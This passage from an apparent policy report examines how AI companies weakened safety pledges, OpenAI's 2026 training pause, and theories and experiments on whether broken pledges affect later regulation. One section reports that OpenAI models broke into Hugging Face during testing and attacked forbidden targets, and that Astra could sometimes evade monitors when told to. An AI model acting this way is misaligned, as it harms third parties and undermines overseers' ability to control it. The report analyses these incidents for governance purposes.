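The rows on Google and Meta come from the analysis by Stelling and colleagues. The main source for later changes at those two companies is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, published in July 2026. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold, with some of the four citing conditions about competitors. The reviewers called this moving the goalposts.

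The institute campaigns for strict regulation of AI, and its choice of reviewers partly reflects this. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several are researchers and advocates with strong concerns about advanced AI. One, Sneha Revanur, founded the advocacy group Encode. The letter grades therefore depend on a demanding view of what companies ought to do. The finding on pause pledges depends less on the reviewers' views, at least for Anthropic and OpenAI, because anyone can compare successive versions of their policies. It is less well supported for Google DeepMind and Meta, because the institute's key findings give no dates or wording for the changes at those companies.

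A company that weakens an ambitious safety promise can still be promising more than one that never made any. Even after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, the Future of Life Institute gave it the highest grades both overall (C+) and for its safety framework (B-). OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C overall, Meta got a D+, and Mistral, which has published no framework, came last with an F.

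### OpenAI's training pause in August 2026

Two months after the index closed its evidence, OpenAI did pause some of its training. This is the most important evidence against the view that pause commitments are worthless. It is tempting to summarise the episode as a pause that followed a Critical rating, but the formal rating came at the end:

- July: OpenAI models break into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI halts some research work immediately, and afterwards pauses reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
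- 7 August: In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announces that it cannot rule out Critical abilities in an unreleased model, Astra, which was not involved in the break-in. It pauses any work on Astra that does not meet stricter security controls.
- 18 August: OpenAI discloses the two-week pause in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned training run of this kind is still on hold.
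- 28 August: OpenAI restarts that run.
- 1 September: It formally rates Astra as Critical and judges the safeguards sufficient for release, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains.
- 3 September: It releases the model as GPT-6 Astra.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety. Smaller training runs continued under tighter controls, but the pause still seems to have been expensive. OpenAI describes "great cost and delays" to its research and estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

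It is harder to say how far the framework caused all this. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) says the framework required the slowdown, and OpenAI did cite the framework on 7 August. The two-week training pause looks more like a response to the break-in, because OpenAI says the pause was meant to secure its training systems afterwards. OpenAI also faced other pressures. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. A company with no framework might have done much the same after such an embarrassing incident.

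Some critics think the halt should have come sooner. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (25 July 2026) that the model involved in the break-in already appeared to meet the Critical criteria. OpenAI evidently disagreed, since it calls Astra the first model it has placed at that level. Whether the earlier model met the criteria depends largely on whether Hugging Face counts as a "hardened" target, a term the criteria leave OpenAI to interpret.

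The release decision also rested on OpenAI's own assessment, and no outsider had to agree. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for the previous model. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, the previous model went after forbidden targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, and that the model could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI probably kept its promise, if its terms allowed a halt to end as soon as the company was satisfied with its own safeguards.

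### Whether one retreat caused another

Companies copied each other when making promises. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. OpenAI acknowledges in footnotes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's updated policy, and that it drew on Meta's framework for its criteria for which risks to track.

The first of those footnotes is also the best evidence that OpenAI may have copied from Anthropic. Anthropic introduced these reports in October 2024, in the same version that widened its competitor clause, so OpenAI's drafters had very likely read that clause before they added their own six months later. This shows only that they had the opportunity to copy it. The two clauses have different conditions, and OpenAI's includes a promise to stay more protective than the rival.

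Anthropic's decision of February 2026 did not set off the other companies' changes, because OpenAI had adopted its competitor clause ten months earlier and Google had also made its safeguards conditional on what other developers did by then. Competition is a better explanation. All of these companies were racing the same rivals, and Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote that a careful developer can do little to reduce risk if another developer is careless.

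Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI still paused in August, although pausing was costly and Anthropic, its closest rival, had already dropped its promise to do so. Axios reports that only days earlier, Anthropic had said its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. OpenAI also announced that it would revise its framework, as it had said in 2025 it expected to do before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the revision to models now reaching thresholds that were imagined years ago, and OpenAI's own statement does not mention Anthropic's change. A revision that removed the commitment to halt and cited rivals' behavior as the reason would be much stronger evidence that weaker commitments spread between companies.

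Competitor clauses could let retreats spread from one company to another, though no company has clearly used one this way yet. OpenAI's clause allows it to weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model with weak ones. Anthropic's promise to match the other companies at the frontier no longer applies if even one of them is careless. Norm erosion normally requires companies to see a violation and lose respect for the standard, but these policies already permit a company to do less in response to a rival's conduct.

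### The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Version 3.0 also changed what Anthropic promises the public if its models start to speed up AI research. The old policy had two thresholds. A model reached the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up the scaling of AI. Version 3.0 has a single threshold, which a model reaches if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had already used this test for the higher threshold.

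Anthropic decides for itself whether a model has reached the threshold. The original wording could have meant a doubling of either progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in capabilities, which is probably harder to double because it also depends on computing power.

Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, crossing this threshold commits the company to ambitious security projects, thorough logging of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and Risk Reports that outside experts review. Anthropic does not have to pause unless one of the two promises about competitors applies, and with OpenAI so close it could hardly claim clear evidence of a lead. The old policy required adequate safeguards before Anthropic trained or deployed such a model, unless it used the competitor clause, but version 3.0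 allows it to go ahead while it works on them.

### Why revising a promise differs from breaking one

A company breaks a promise when it acts against a text still in force, as xAI did when it missed its own three-month deadline without comment. It revises a promise when it first changes the text and announces the change. People who relied on the promise may lose the same protection either way, but lawmakers can learn different things from the two failures about what a binding rule would need.

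A breach suggests that nobody was checking or that those caught faced no consequences, and penalties can help with both problems. Penalties for breaching one's own framework would not have stopped Anthropic from adopting version 3.0, because it amended its framework rather than breaching it. To prevent such changes, a law would have to limit how companies amend their frameworks or set minimum requirements that companies cannot remove.

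A company that revises a promise openly also gives reasons, which lawmakers can test. Scholars of international norms similarly distinguish openly disputing a standard from quietly violating it. Anthropic's main reason implies that a rule binding every developer would solve a problem that one developer's promise cannot. In its policy, the company concludes that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers, possibly through national regulation. Williams and Freund reply that a company that believes this should campaign harder for such rules than Anthropic has, but lawmakers can accept Anthropic's argument without trusting its motives.

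The hardest cases to judge are those in which a company revises a promise just as it is about to constrain the company. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the month the standard took effect, and it replaced a research threshold when it could barely rule out having crossed it. OpenAI began rewriting its framework while it was holding a model that might be Critical. Each company had a reasonable explanation, and safety policies should change as companies learn more about their models. But a company that can choose both the new text and the date of the change can loosen a commitment just when the old text would have bound it.

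## Theories of how a broken promise affects a later rule

Whether these failures affect later binding rules depends on why companies broke or loosened their promises and what everyone else concluded from it. Hardly anyone has written theory about AI pledges. The closest work comes from scholars of international law, since governments also make promises to each other that no court can readily enforce, and from economists who study voluntary agreements on pollution. They disagree about a lot, partly because they are trying to explain different parts of credibility.

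### Confusion or cost

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that governments seldom break treaties on purpose. They assume that governments tend to comply, because negotiators mostly agree to terms that suit them, officials then follow the rules routinely, and nobody has time to recalculate the costs and benefits repeatedly. They admit that no one can prove this assumption or the opposite one, that governments comply only when it benefits them. They adopt theirs because they think it is more useful to people trying to improve compliance.

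On this view, most apparent breaches have more innocent causes. The wording may be ambiguous, a government may lack the money or expertise to do what it promised, or the change may take longer than the treaty allowed. One of Chayes and Chayes's examples of ambiguity looks a lot like an AI company's safety framework. The Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence without breaching a treaty that restricted such tests. It set up a legal unit in the Defense Department, which checked each test against the department's own classified rules and concluded that the tests complied. Chayes and Chayes think the unit applied its rules conscientiously. But no Soviet lawyer had seen the rules, and they doubt that the US government would have accepted the same procedure from the Soviet Union.

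If they are right about AI companies too, a broken pledge is weak evidence of bad faith and does little lasting harm. A law that defines its terms and gives companies time to adapt should do much better than the pledge. Parts of the record fit this quite well. The frameworks use words like "severe" without giving a measurable condition for them, and Anthropic found its own thresholds ambiguous when it tried to apply them.

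Ambiguity and incapacity don't seem to explain why Mistral and Z.ai missed the Seoul deadline and, more than a year later, had still published nothing. The promise was to publish a document by a known date, nine months away, and a company that can train a leading model can presumably write one.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that governments usually comply with treaties and that punishment is rare, but they think Chayes and Chayes draw the wrong lesson from this. They compare Chayes and Chayes to a school board member who cuts an orchestra's rehearsals by 75%, finds no increase in mistakes at its concerts, and decides that rehearsals are useless. The orchestra may have switched to easier pieces. Governments likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they may comply so well because they mostly promise what they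 would have done anyway.

Downs and colleagues call the missing variable depth, meaning how far a treaty requires a government to depart from what it would otherwise have done. To show why depth matters, they model two countries that each charge 100% tariffs. Both would gain from cutting tariffs together, but each would gain even more by keeping its own high while the other cut. The only deterrent is that the cheated country will raise its tariffs again for a while. In their example, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of at most about 37%.

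The AI pledges show a similar pattern. All sixteen White House signatories kept the easy promise to describe what their models can do, but four leading companies weakened or dropped the harder promise to pause. Keeping an easy pledge is therefore poor evidence that companies will obey a demanding law, unless that law carries large penalties. Lawmakers who cannot pass large penalties may have to choose between a modest law and one that companies ignore.

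Even the missed deadline is compatible with this theory. Publishing a framework takes little effort, but there was no penalty for not publishing one, so a small inconvenience could be enough to make a company miss the deadline.

The theory is hard to test because measuring a promise's depth requires estimating what the signers would have done without it. Downs and colleagues call their estimates crude, and nobody has a good estimate for the AI pledges. Downs and colleagues also concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for international cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined. If safeguards became much cheaper, companies might keep even strict promises without new penalties.

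The two accounts can both be partly true. Their predictions would differ most clearly if a law clarified a duty without raising the penalty for ignoring it. Chayes and Chayes would expect the clearer wording to improve compliance considerably, whereas Downs and colleagues would expect little improvement for any duty that was expensive to meet.

### What a breach reveals about a company

A breach may also matter because of what others learn from it. Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, argues that governments value a reputation for compliance because it makes their promises believable, which lets them get more in return. Thompson, discussing Guzman's later book, adds that governments also have an incentive to comply because others may respond to a breach by ceasing to cooperate or by punishing it.

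In Guzman's model, a government's reputation changes only when its actions differ from what observers expected. They expect a government with a good reputation to comply even when compliance is fairly burdensome, and one with a bad reputation to comply only when it is easy. For example, Iceland's reputation would not improve if it promised not to invade Lesotho and kept its word, because nobody expects it to invade. A government loses little reputation by neglecting an environmental treaty during a civil war, because observers don't expect it to send inspectors into a war zone.

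A calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that companies are either committed to safety or opportunists, and an observer gives each possibility a 50% chance. Committed companies break costly pledges 10% of the time and opportunists 70% of the time. If a company breaks such a pledge, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that it is committed:

(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.05 ÷ 0.40 = 12.5%

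The same method works for other events. All the percentages here are invented, and the row for two breaches assumes the company made the two decisions independently.

| What the company does | Chance if committed | Chance if opportunist | New belief that it is committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks one costly pledge | 10% | 70% | 12.5% |
| Breaks two costly pledges | 1% | 49% | 2% |
| Keeps one costly pledge | 90% | 30% | 75% |
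| Keeps a cheap pledge | 99% | 95% | 51% |
| Breaks a pledge that hardly anyone could afford to keep | 90% | 95% | 49% |

The result depends heavily on how often committed companies break their pledges. If they broke costly pledges 35% of the time instead of 10%, an observer's belief that a company is committed would fall only to 33% after one breach. The dispute between Chayes and Chayes and their critics therefore matters here too, because an observer learns less from a breach when confusion and incapacity cause breaches more often.

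Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, doubt that a government has a single reputation, because the same government often keeps some kinds of agreement much more reliably than others. The United States fell behind on its United Nations dues while paying its NATO bills, and officials in each organisation cared mainly about payments to their own organisation. Downs and Jones argue that a breach should lower trust in another agreement only if similar shocks affect the burden of complying with both, and the government values the other agreement no more than the one it broke.

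The first condition probably holds for a pledge and a law on the same subject. A rival's release that makes it expensive to delay a model does so whether the duty to delay comes from the Seoul pledge or from a statute. The second condition probably fails when the law has serious penalties, because a company has much more to lose by breaking the law than by breaking the pledge. Mistral may be an example, if it did write a framework for its EU regulator though it never published one for the Seoul pledge. Downs and Jones would worry more about the next pledge, such as the accord of September 2026, which companies may well value about as little as the last one.

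Guzman replies that separate reputations can strengthen compliance in the areas a government cares about. If a government's reputation on trade depends only on its trade record, each trade dispute affects that reputation more. An AI company might similarly protect its record with the regulator who controls access to a large market, and care much less about its record at summits. Guzman does not try to settle how far reputations spill over from one area to another. How far they spill over between pledges and laws is an empirical question.

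### When reputation matters under a law

An opportunist complies with a binding rule, even without good intentions, if the penalty for a violation, multiplied by the chance that the authorities detect and punish it, exceeds the cost of compliance.

The table shows a hypothetical company with an annual turnover of $20 billion and a safety duty that would cost $10 million to meet. It compares a fine capped at $1 million, the most California's SB 53 allows per violation, with a fine of 3% of turnover, the EU's maximum for a company of this size.

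| | $1 million cap | 3% of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fine | $1 million | $600 million |
| Expected fine if the chance of punishment is 50% | $0.5 million | $300 million |
| Chance of punishment above which compliance pays | None is high enough | About 1.7% |

Even if the authorities catch every violation, the capped fine alone cannot deter this company unless they count at least ten separate violations. With the turnover fine, complying is cheaper than violating the rule even if the authorities would catch only one violation in 50.

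Combined with the earlier example, this shows that a damaged reputation matters when the penalty is too small to change how opportunists behave. Before any breach, an observer would expect the company to meet a costly duty 60% of the time, the average of 90% for committed companies and 30% for opportunists. After a breach, the figure is 37.5%. If the law has only the capped fine, it stays at about 37.5%, since opportunists have no new reason to comply. If the law has the turnover fine, opportunists should comply about as often as committed companies, roughly 90% of the time, so the company's type hardly matters. The broken pledge is therefore a good reason to want a large penalty, but with one in place it gives little reason to expect the law to fail.

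The EU's 3% fine is a maximum, and the European Commission may fine a company much less or spend years in dialogue with it first. A fine based only on turnover would also do little to deter a young company with little revenue, which might still have a very capable model. At a turnover of $100 million, 3% is $3 million, well short of the $10 million cost of compliance. The EU's law addresses this by setting the maximum at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that breaks the law may also face court orders or lose customers and staff.

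A small fixed fine may even reduce the damage a violation does to a company's reputation. Brewster (2013) argues that when an international agreement specifies a remedy for breach, it can in effect set a price. A government that pays can present the matter as settled, so its reputation suffers less than it would have without the remedy. By the same reasoning, an AI company that pays its $1 million fine might look better than one that broke a pledge with no penalty. Brewster says only that such provisions can sometimes have this effect. It seems less likely where the public regards a violation as a moral failing rather than a choice to leave a bargain.

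Regulators' reputations also affect whether companies expect enforcement. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that a regulator is strict, then sees a rival break a voluntary pledge without punishment. If no regulator had the power to punish that breach, strict and lenient regulators would have acted identically, so the company's estimate should stay at 50%. If the rival instead breaks a law and goes unpunished, the estimate should fall. For example, if strict regulators leave such violations unpunished 20% of the time and lenient ones 90%, it falls to about 18%. Ignoring an early violation of a law could therefore damage a regulator's reputation far more than all the deadlines companies have missed since the Seoul summit.

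This is slightly too generous to governments, which could at least have named the companies that missed the deadline. If a strict government would have stayed silent half the time and a lenient one 90% of the time, silence should lower a company's belief that the government is strict from 50% to 36%. But most of the governments that hosted the summits aren't the ones enforcing the new laws, so a company has little reason to judge the European Commission or a state attorney general by how the British government responded to a broken pledge.

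### How a shared standard weakens

Unlike reputation, which concerns one company's record, norm erosion concerns the standard that all companies share. A company that has kept its own promises may start to ignore that standard once it thinks that nobody else accepts it.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, think the effect of a public challenge to a norm depends on what the challenger disputes, whereas some researchers see any such challenge as a step towards the norm's decline. In a dispute over application, everyone accepts the norm but disagrees about whether it covers a particular case or what it requires there. Such disputes are normal, because drafters cannot foresee every situation, and they can strengthen a norm by making it more precise. A dispute over validity is about whether the norm should be obeyed at all. A norm is likely to erode when disputes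 shift from application to validity and do not stop.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann call a norm stable as long as people still describe violations as violations and compliance remains fairly high. They expect the most argument over abstract norms that require action, and the least over precise norms that forbid something. "Manage severe risks" is an example of the first kind, and "do not release this model" of the second. Endless argument over what the Seoul commitments require is therefore roughly what one should expect, and it does not mean that the commitments are collapsing.

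Google defended its late model card by arguing that an "experimental" release did not yet require one, so it was disputing how its commitment applied. The sixty British parliamentarians who accused Google of breaking its word may have strengthened the norm by treating the delay as a violation.

Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment is harder to classify because it could both weaken the norm behind the pledge and strengthen the case for a law. The company disputed the validity of a promise that binds one developer, but not of a rule that binds them all. Arguing that the safeguards are unnecessary because the dangers are imaginary would be much worse for a later law, since lawmakers would then have to defend its purpose as well as its design.

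The theory explains silence less well. Z.ai has published nothing, and it has not argued that the Seoul deadline was unfair or did not apply to it. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann accept that constant non-compliance will eventually destroy a norm even if nobody disputes it openly, so the type of dispute cannot be the only thing that matters. The types also overlap in practice, because a company that finds a reason to exempt every release from the norm has more or less rejected it.

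*International Norm Disputes (2023)*, a book comparing six norms, supports the distinction, and the treaty record offers a further check. Researchers disagree about whether to measure a norm's strength by its legal status, by compliance, or by how widely governments endorse it. They have often reached competing conclusions, according to the review chapter *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations (2025)*. The norm that AI companies should publish safety frameworks has become much stronger in legal status since 2024, but compliance with the Seoul pledge barely changed between March and December 2025.

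### Soft law as a step towards hard law

The White House called its commitments a bridge to government action, which assumes that a weak promise can lead to a stronger rule. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, give the standard account of why parties would start with a weaker commitment. Hard law combines binding obligations, precise wording, and delegation of authority to a third party, such as a court, to interpret and apply the rules. Soft law relaxes at least one of these. It is easier to agree on, leaves room to learn when the facts are uncertain, and lets parties with different interests compromise.

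All these advantages applied to AI in 2023. Nobody knew how to measure most of the dangers, Congress was unlikely to agree on a statute, and a precise rule might have been out of date within a year. Chayes and Chayes describe a similar strategy in environmental treaties, where governments start with modest duties and tighten them as they learn. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer required little more than cooperation on research. Two years later governments agreed to halve their use of the most damaging chemicals, and by 1990 they had agreed to phase them out.

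On this account, lawmakers can learn more from a failed pledge than from one that everyone kept easily, because the way it failed indicates what the law should add. If the pledge's thresholds were vague, the law should word them more precisely. If a company missed a deadline without consequences, the law should make the obligation binding and attach a penalty. If companies judged their own compliance, as OpenAI did before it released Astra, the law should give that job to someone else. The independent audits that Illinois will require are a step in that direction.

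Abbott and Snidal explain why parties choose soft law first, but they don't predict that it will turn into hard law or explain what would lead parties to make that change. They argue that soft law is often worth having for its own sake, and parties who are comfortable with it may stop there. The ozone treaties are a famous success, but other agreements that began just as modestly never went further and are easily forgotten. Even the ozone case is disputed, since Downs and colleagues note that most of the cuts came before governments ratified the agreement to make them.

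### Pledges that keep a law away

The economics of forestalling, in which companies act voluntarily to head off a law, suggests why a binding rule might never follow a voluntary commitment. Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli (1998) modelled a polluter that negotiates a voluntary agreement with a regulator while both know that the legislature may act if the talks fail. Suppose a law would cost a company 100 units and has a 40% chance of passing. The expected cost is 40, so a company that cares only about the average outcome will spend up to 40 on voluntary measures if they are certain to prevent the law.

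How much of the 40 the company actually spends depends on bargaining power. It may spend nearly all of it if the regulator can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and much less if the company makes the offer. The amount also falls if the pledge doesn't fully protect the company from a law. If voluntary measures would only reduce the chance of a law from 40% to 10%, they are worth 30 to the company.

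Chayes and Chayes describe roughly this kind of case from the Nixon years. An international trade agreement prohibited import quotas, so American lawyers devised an arrangement in which Japanese steelmakers "volunteered" to limit their sales to the United States. The steelmakers may well have expected official action if they refused.

In the simplest version of the model the company makes its payment and the story ends. With AI pledges the company promises first and decides later whether to perform, so a breach changes the calculation. Say that keeping the pledge costs 30, and compare three responses to a breach:

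| Response to the breach | Chance of a law afterwards | Expected cost of breaking the pledge | Choice for a company that expects this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers revive the bill | 40% | 40 | Keep the pledge, at a cost of 30 |
| Nobody reacts | 10% | 10 | Break it and save 20 |
| The breach becomes a scandal | 70% | 70 | Keep it |

If companies see that nobody reacts to a broken pledge, they learn that the regulatory threat was weaker than they thought. They will spend at most 10 on the next pledge, and the regulator has lost most of its bargaining power. This is probably the clearest way an unpunished breach could do harm. It weakens later pledges, and also a later law if companies conclude that the legislature is unwilling to act.

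A scandal has the opposite effect, raising the threat from 40 to 70. But lawmakers who have just watched a pledge fail may refuse to accept another in place of a law. If they do, voluntary measures can't prevent legislation, however large the threat, and the company might do better to spend its money on shaping the bill.

John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett (2000) argue that companies can prevent a law by voluntarily doing just enough that campaigning for it is no longer worth the cost. Suppose a law would be worth 50 to campaigners and a campaign would cost them 20. If companies voluntarily provide 35 of the 50, the law would add only 15, so the campaigners would not act. If the companies then deliver only 10, the law would add 40, and a campaign would be worthwhile again. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett also found that companies cut their toxic emissions more where membership of conservation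 groups, their measure of the regulatory threat, had grown. They add that everyone can be better off when voluntary action saves the cost of a political fight.

That conclusion assumes that campaigners can see what companies deliver. For 168 of the 480 White House scores, outsiders could not tell whether the company had delivered, and a company may get the full political benefit of a promise that nobody can check. An unverifiable pledge might therefore delay a law longer than a visibly broken one.

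Both models are easier to apply to one company than to twenty. If the industry's pledges prevent a law, every AI developer benefits, even those that ignore their own pledges, so each has a reason to leave the expense to the others. But a single highly visible breach could bring regulation on all of them, which gives careful companies some reason to press the others to keep their pledges. The 40% is also never known, and companies can try to lower it directly by lobbying, which may be cheaper than safety work.

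### Where companies differ from states

Most of these theories assume that no government has authority over the parties, but AI companies are subject to governments. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so one with overly demanding terms may lose members. A legislature can bind companies that object, including those that never signed a pledge. DeepSeek had no obligations under the Seoul commitments, but it would have to comply with applicable law in any market where it wanted to operate. Lawmakers can therefore regulate a company that broke its pledge even if it doesn't trust them or sign a new agreement.

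Ambiguity is also easier to resolve inside a country. Chayes and Chayes observe that domestic courts can settle what a disputed rule means, whereas governments usually have no compulsory way to settle such disputes with each other. A company that uses the word "severe" in its own framework and decides what counts as severe is in the position of the Pentagon's legal unit. Under a statute, a judge or regulator may eventually reject the company's interpretation.

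Punishment also works differently for countries and regulators. A country that retaliates by raising tariffs hurts its own consumers, and Downs and Jones explain that a threat to end cooperation forever is hard to believe, because both sides would later gain by resuming it. A regulator loses much less by imposing a fine, but it may still hesitate to take a popular model off the market because that would hurt everyone who uses it.

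The comparison with states becomes more accurate when the government cannot or will not act. The forestalling example depends on the 40% chance of a law. As that chance approaches zero, only reputation and rivalry restrain companies, which is roughly the situation of states. American companies were closer to this situation when Congress was deadlocked and no U.S. state had acted than they are now. The comparison also still applies to developers in different countries, since neither California nor the EU can make a Chinese company pause a model that it offers only at home.

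The table shows what each theory implies for a law that follows a broken pledge. A dash means the theory makes no clear prediction.

| Theory | Companies expect enforcement | Companies comply | Lawmakers and the public support the rule | The rule demands something substantial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity and incapacity | – | Better than under the pledge, if the law is clear and allows enough time | Little change, because the failure looks excusable | Modest at first, then stricter |
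| Shallow promises | Only if penalties are large enough | High for cheap duties; high for costly ones only with large penalties | – | Not much, unless lawmakers also raise penalties |
| One general reputation | Little change, unless the same authority ignored the breach | Worse among pledge-breakers, where penalties are small | Higher, as people stop trusting pledges | – |
| Separate reputations | Little change | Little carry-over from the pledge if the law has serious penalties | Less trust in similar pledges | – |
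| Norm erosion | Lower, if nobody calls the breach a breach | Lower, as companies stop accepting the standard | Lower if companies discredit the standard; otherwise unchanged or higher | Less, if disputes reach the standard's purpose |
| Soft law first | Higher, once a third party applies the rule | Better, if drafters learn from the failure | Higher, if the pledge built agreement on the aims | More, as drafters add precision and penalties |
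| Forestalling | Lower after an ignored breach, higher after a scandal | – | Higher if campaigners can see the breach; little change if they cannot | Less, if companies turn from pledges to lobbying over the bill |

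## Experiments on failed promises and support for regulation

The theories disagree about what people do after a promise fails. Researchers can test parts of this disagreement by randomly assigning who hears about a pledge or which rules people play a game under. No one seems to have published an experiment comparing people told that an AI company had broken a safety pledge with people told that it had kept it. The closest evidence comes from experiments on environmental promises, threats of war, and games played for a few dollars. It suggests that a pledge can reduce demand for a law, and that exposing a weak pledge can restore that demand to about its original level but probably not much higher. Habits learned under weak rules carry over, but they seem to matter much less once there are penalties.

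### Whether a pledge lowers demand for law

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments to test whether voters, activists and government officials still wanted strict government rules after being told about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Audubon, an American bird conservation group, helped them study the activists. Fairly modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter regulation, as the forestalling model predicts. The result for officials matters most here because they are closer to the people who write laws.

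The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. The AI pledges fall well short of that, since some leading developers never signed in Seoul and six signatories have published no safety framework. If the environmental result also holds for AI, these gaps make the pledges less effective at protecting the whole industry from regulation, including the companies that kept their word. But voters and officials would have to know about the gaps, and few people follow which companies have published a framework.

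Two other experiments on corporate practices found that announcing a voluntary change can increase, rather than reduce, public support for a law requiring it, though the effect depended on people's politics. Support may rise because the announcement alerts people to a problem they had not thought needed a law.

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein (2019) tested a similar kind of displacement with two government policies, a carbon tax of $40 a ton and a nudge, which steers people's choices but leaves them free to choose otherwise. Under the nudge, electricity companies would enrol customers in a green energy plan unless they opted out. Participants imagined that they were policymakers and decided what to implement. In the early studies, some could choose only whether to have the tax, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Later studies varied which policy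 people decided on first.

| Decision | People compared | Support for the costly policy without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Carbon tax, repeat of the same test | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Carbon tax, with its costs stressed | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Carbon tax, with its costs stressed, in a further study | 402 | 45% | 26% |
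| Carbon tax, but with a nudge about pensions | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| Carbon tax, varying the order | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Higher social security contributions, varying the order | 401 | 59% | 41% |
| Carbon tax, policy school graduates | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| Higher social security contributions, policy school graduates | 320 | 64% | 54% |

Some of these differences are too small to be statistically significant on their own, but the environmental studies combined show an effect of 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.37). The pension nudge had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so people weren't just reluctant to choose two policies. They gave up the costly policy only when the mild one addressed the same problem. The graduates' results are also notable because 54% of them had held a job that involved public policy.

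Displacement went in only one direction. People who first decided on the tax were just as willing to adopt the nudge afterwards, with support averaging 86%. If this applies to AI, the order of events since 2023 was unfavourable to a law, because companies offered mild pledges first and Congress was supposed to follow with a costly law. A legislature that passed a law first could probably still get pledges from companies afterwards.

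An important difference is that Hagmann and colleagues offered people a choice between policies that a government would carry out, so participants did not have to consider whether a company would keep its word.

### What happens when people learn that a measure is weak

Hagmann and colleagues' last experiment comes closest to testing what happens when a weak pledge is exposed. Support for a carbon tax was 70% among people who decided on the tax first and 60% among those who decided on the nudge first. Another group also considered the nudge first, but read that its total effect would be small and that most carbon emissions came from other sources, and 72% of them supported the tax. Each group had just under 200 people, so the estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the increase from 60% to 72% runs from 1 to 21 percentage points.

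The researchers' explanation is that people easily overrate a nudge because they want to believe it can solve a problem without their paying much. When they learn how little it does, they lose that hope and again see the costly policy as necessary. An AI pledge could work the same way. A voter who thinks that companies already test their models thoroughly has little reason to want a law, but might want one after learning that most of the frameworks define no measurable limit on risk.

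Mistaken beliefs can't be the whole explanation, since the nudge also reduced support for the tax among people who already rated the tax as more effective. Hagmann and colleagues suspect that people find it hard to keep up motivated reasoning when they are corrected at the moment of decision. If they are right, timing would matter a lot, and news of a broken pledge may help a bill that is before a legislature that week but do little for one that failed a year earlier.

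Support also recovered only to 72% after the correction, essentially the same as the 70% among people who had never considered the nudge before deciding. So the experiment supports the idea that exposure can undo forestalling, but it gives no reason to think that a failed pledge makes a law more popular than it would have been without the pledge.

A company's broken promise might produce a stronger reaction than a weak measure, though, because it also gives people a reason to doubt the company's honesty. The nudge would have done what its designers said it would, but with only a small effect.

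Kolcava (2022), *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, comes closer to testing that. The study surveyed 2,112 Swiss adults, chosen to match the voting population, in late 2019. They read about one of two real industries, retailers that use plastic packaging or car importers. Some then read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. Others read about the industry's voluntary measures, such as the retailers' promise to cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes by the end of 2020. The rest read the same description followed by an accusation that the companies were greenwashing, or exaggerating what they did for the environment.

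Kolcava expected the accusation to work in two steps. People would first come to think that companies were doing less than they claimed. They would then see more benefit in additional government policy, think it would be less expensive for companies to do more, and so demand more regulation. Only the first step worked well. The accusation weakened people's beliefs that voluntary measures were effective and that protecting the environment was compatible with making profits, but their support for government regulation changed only modestly.

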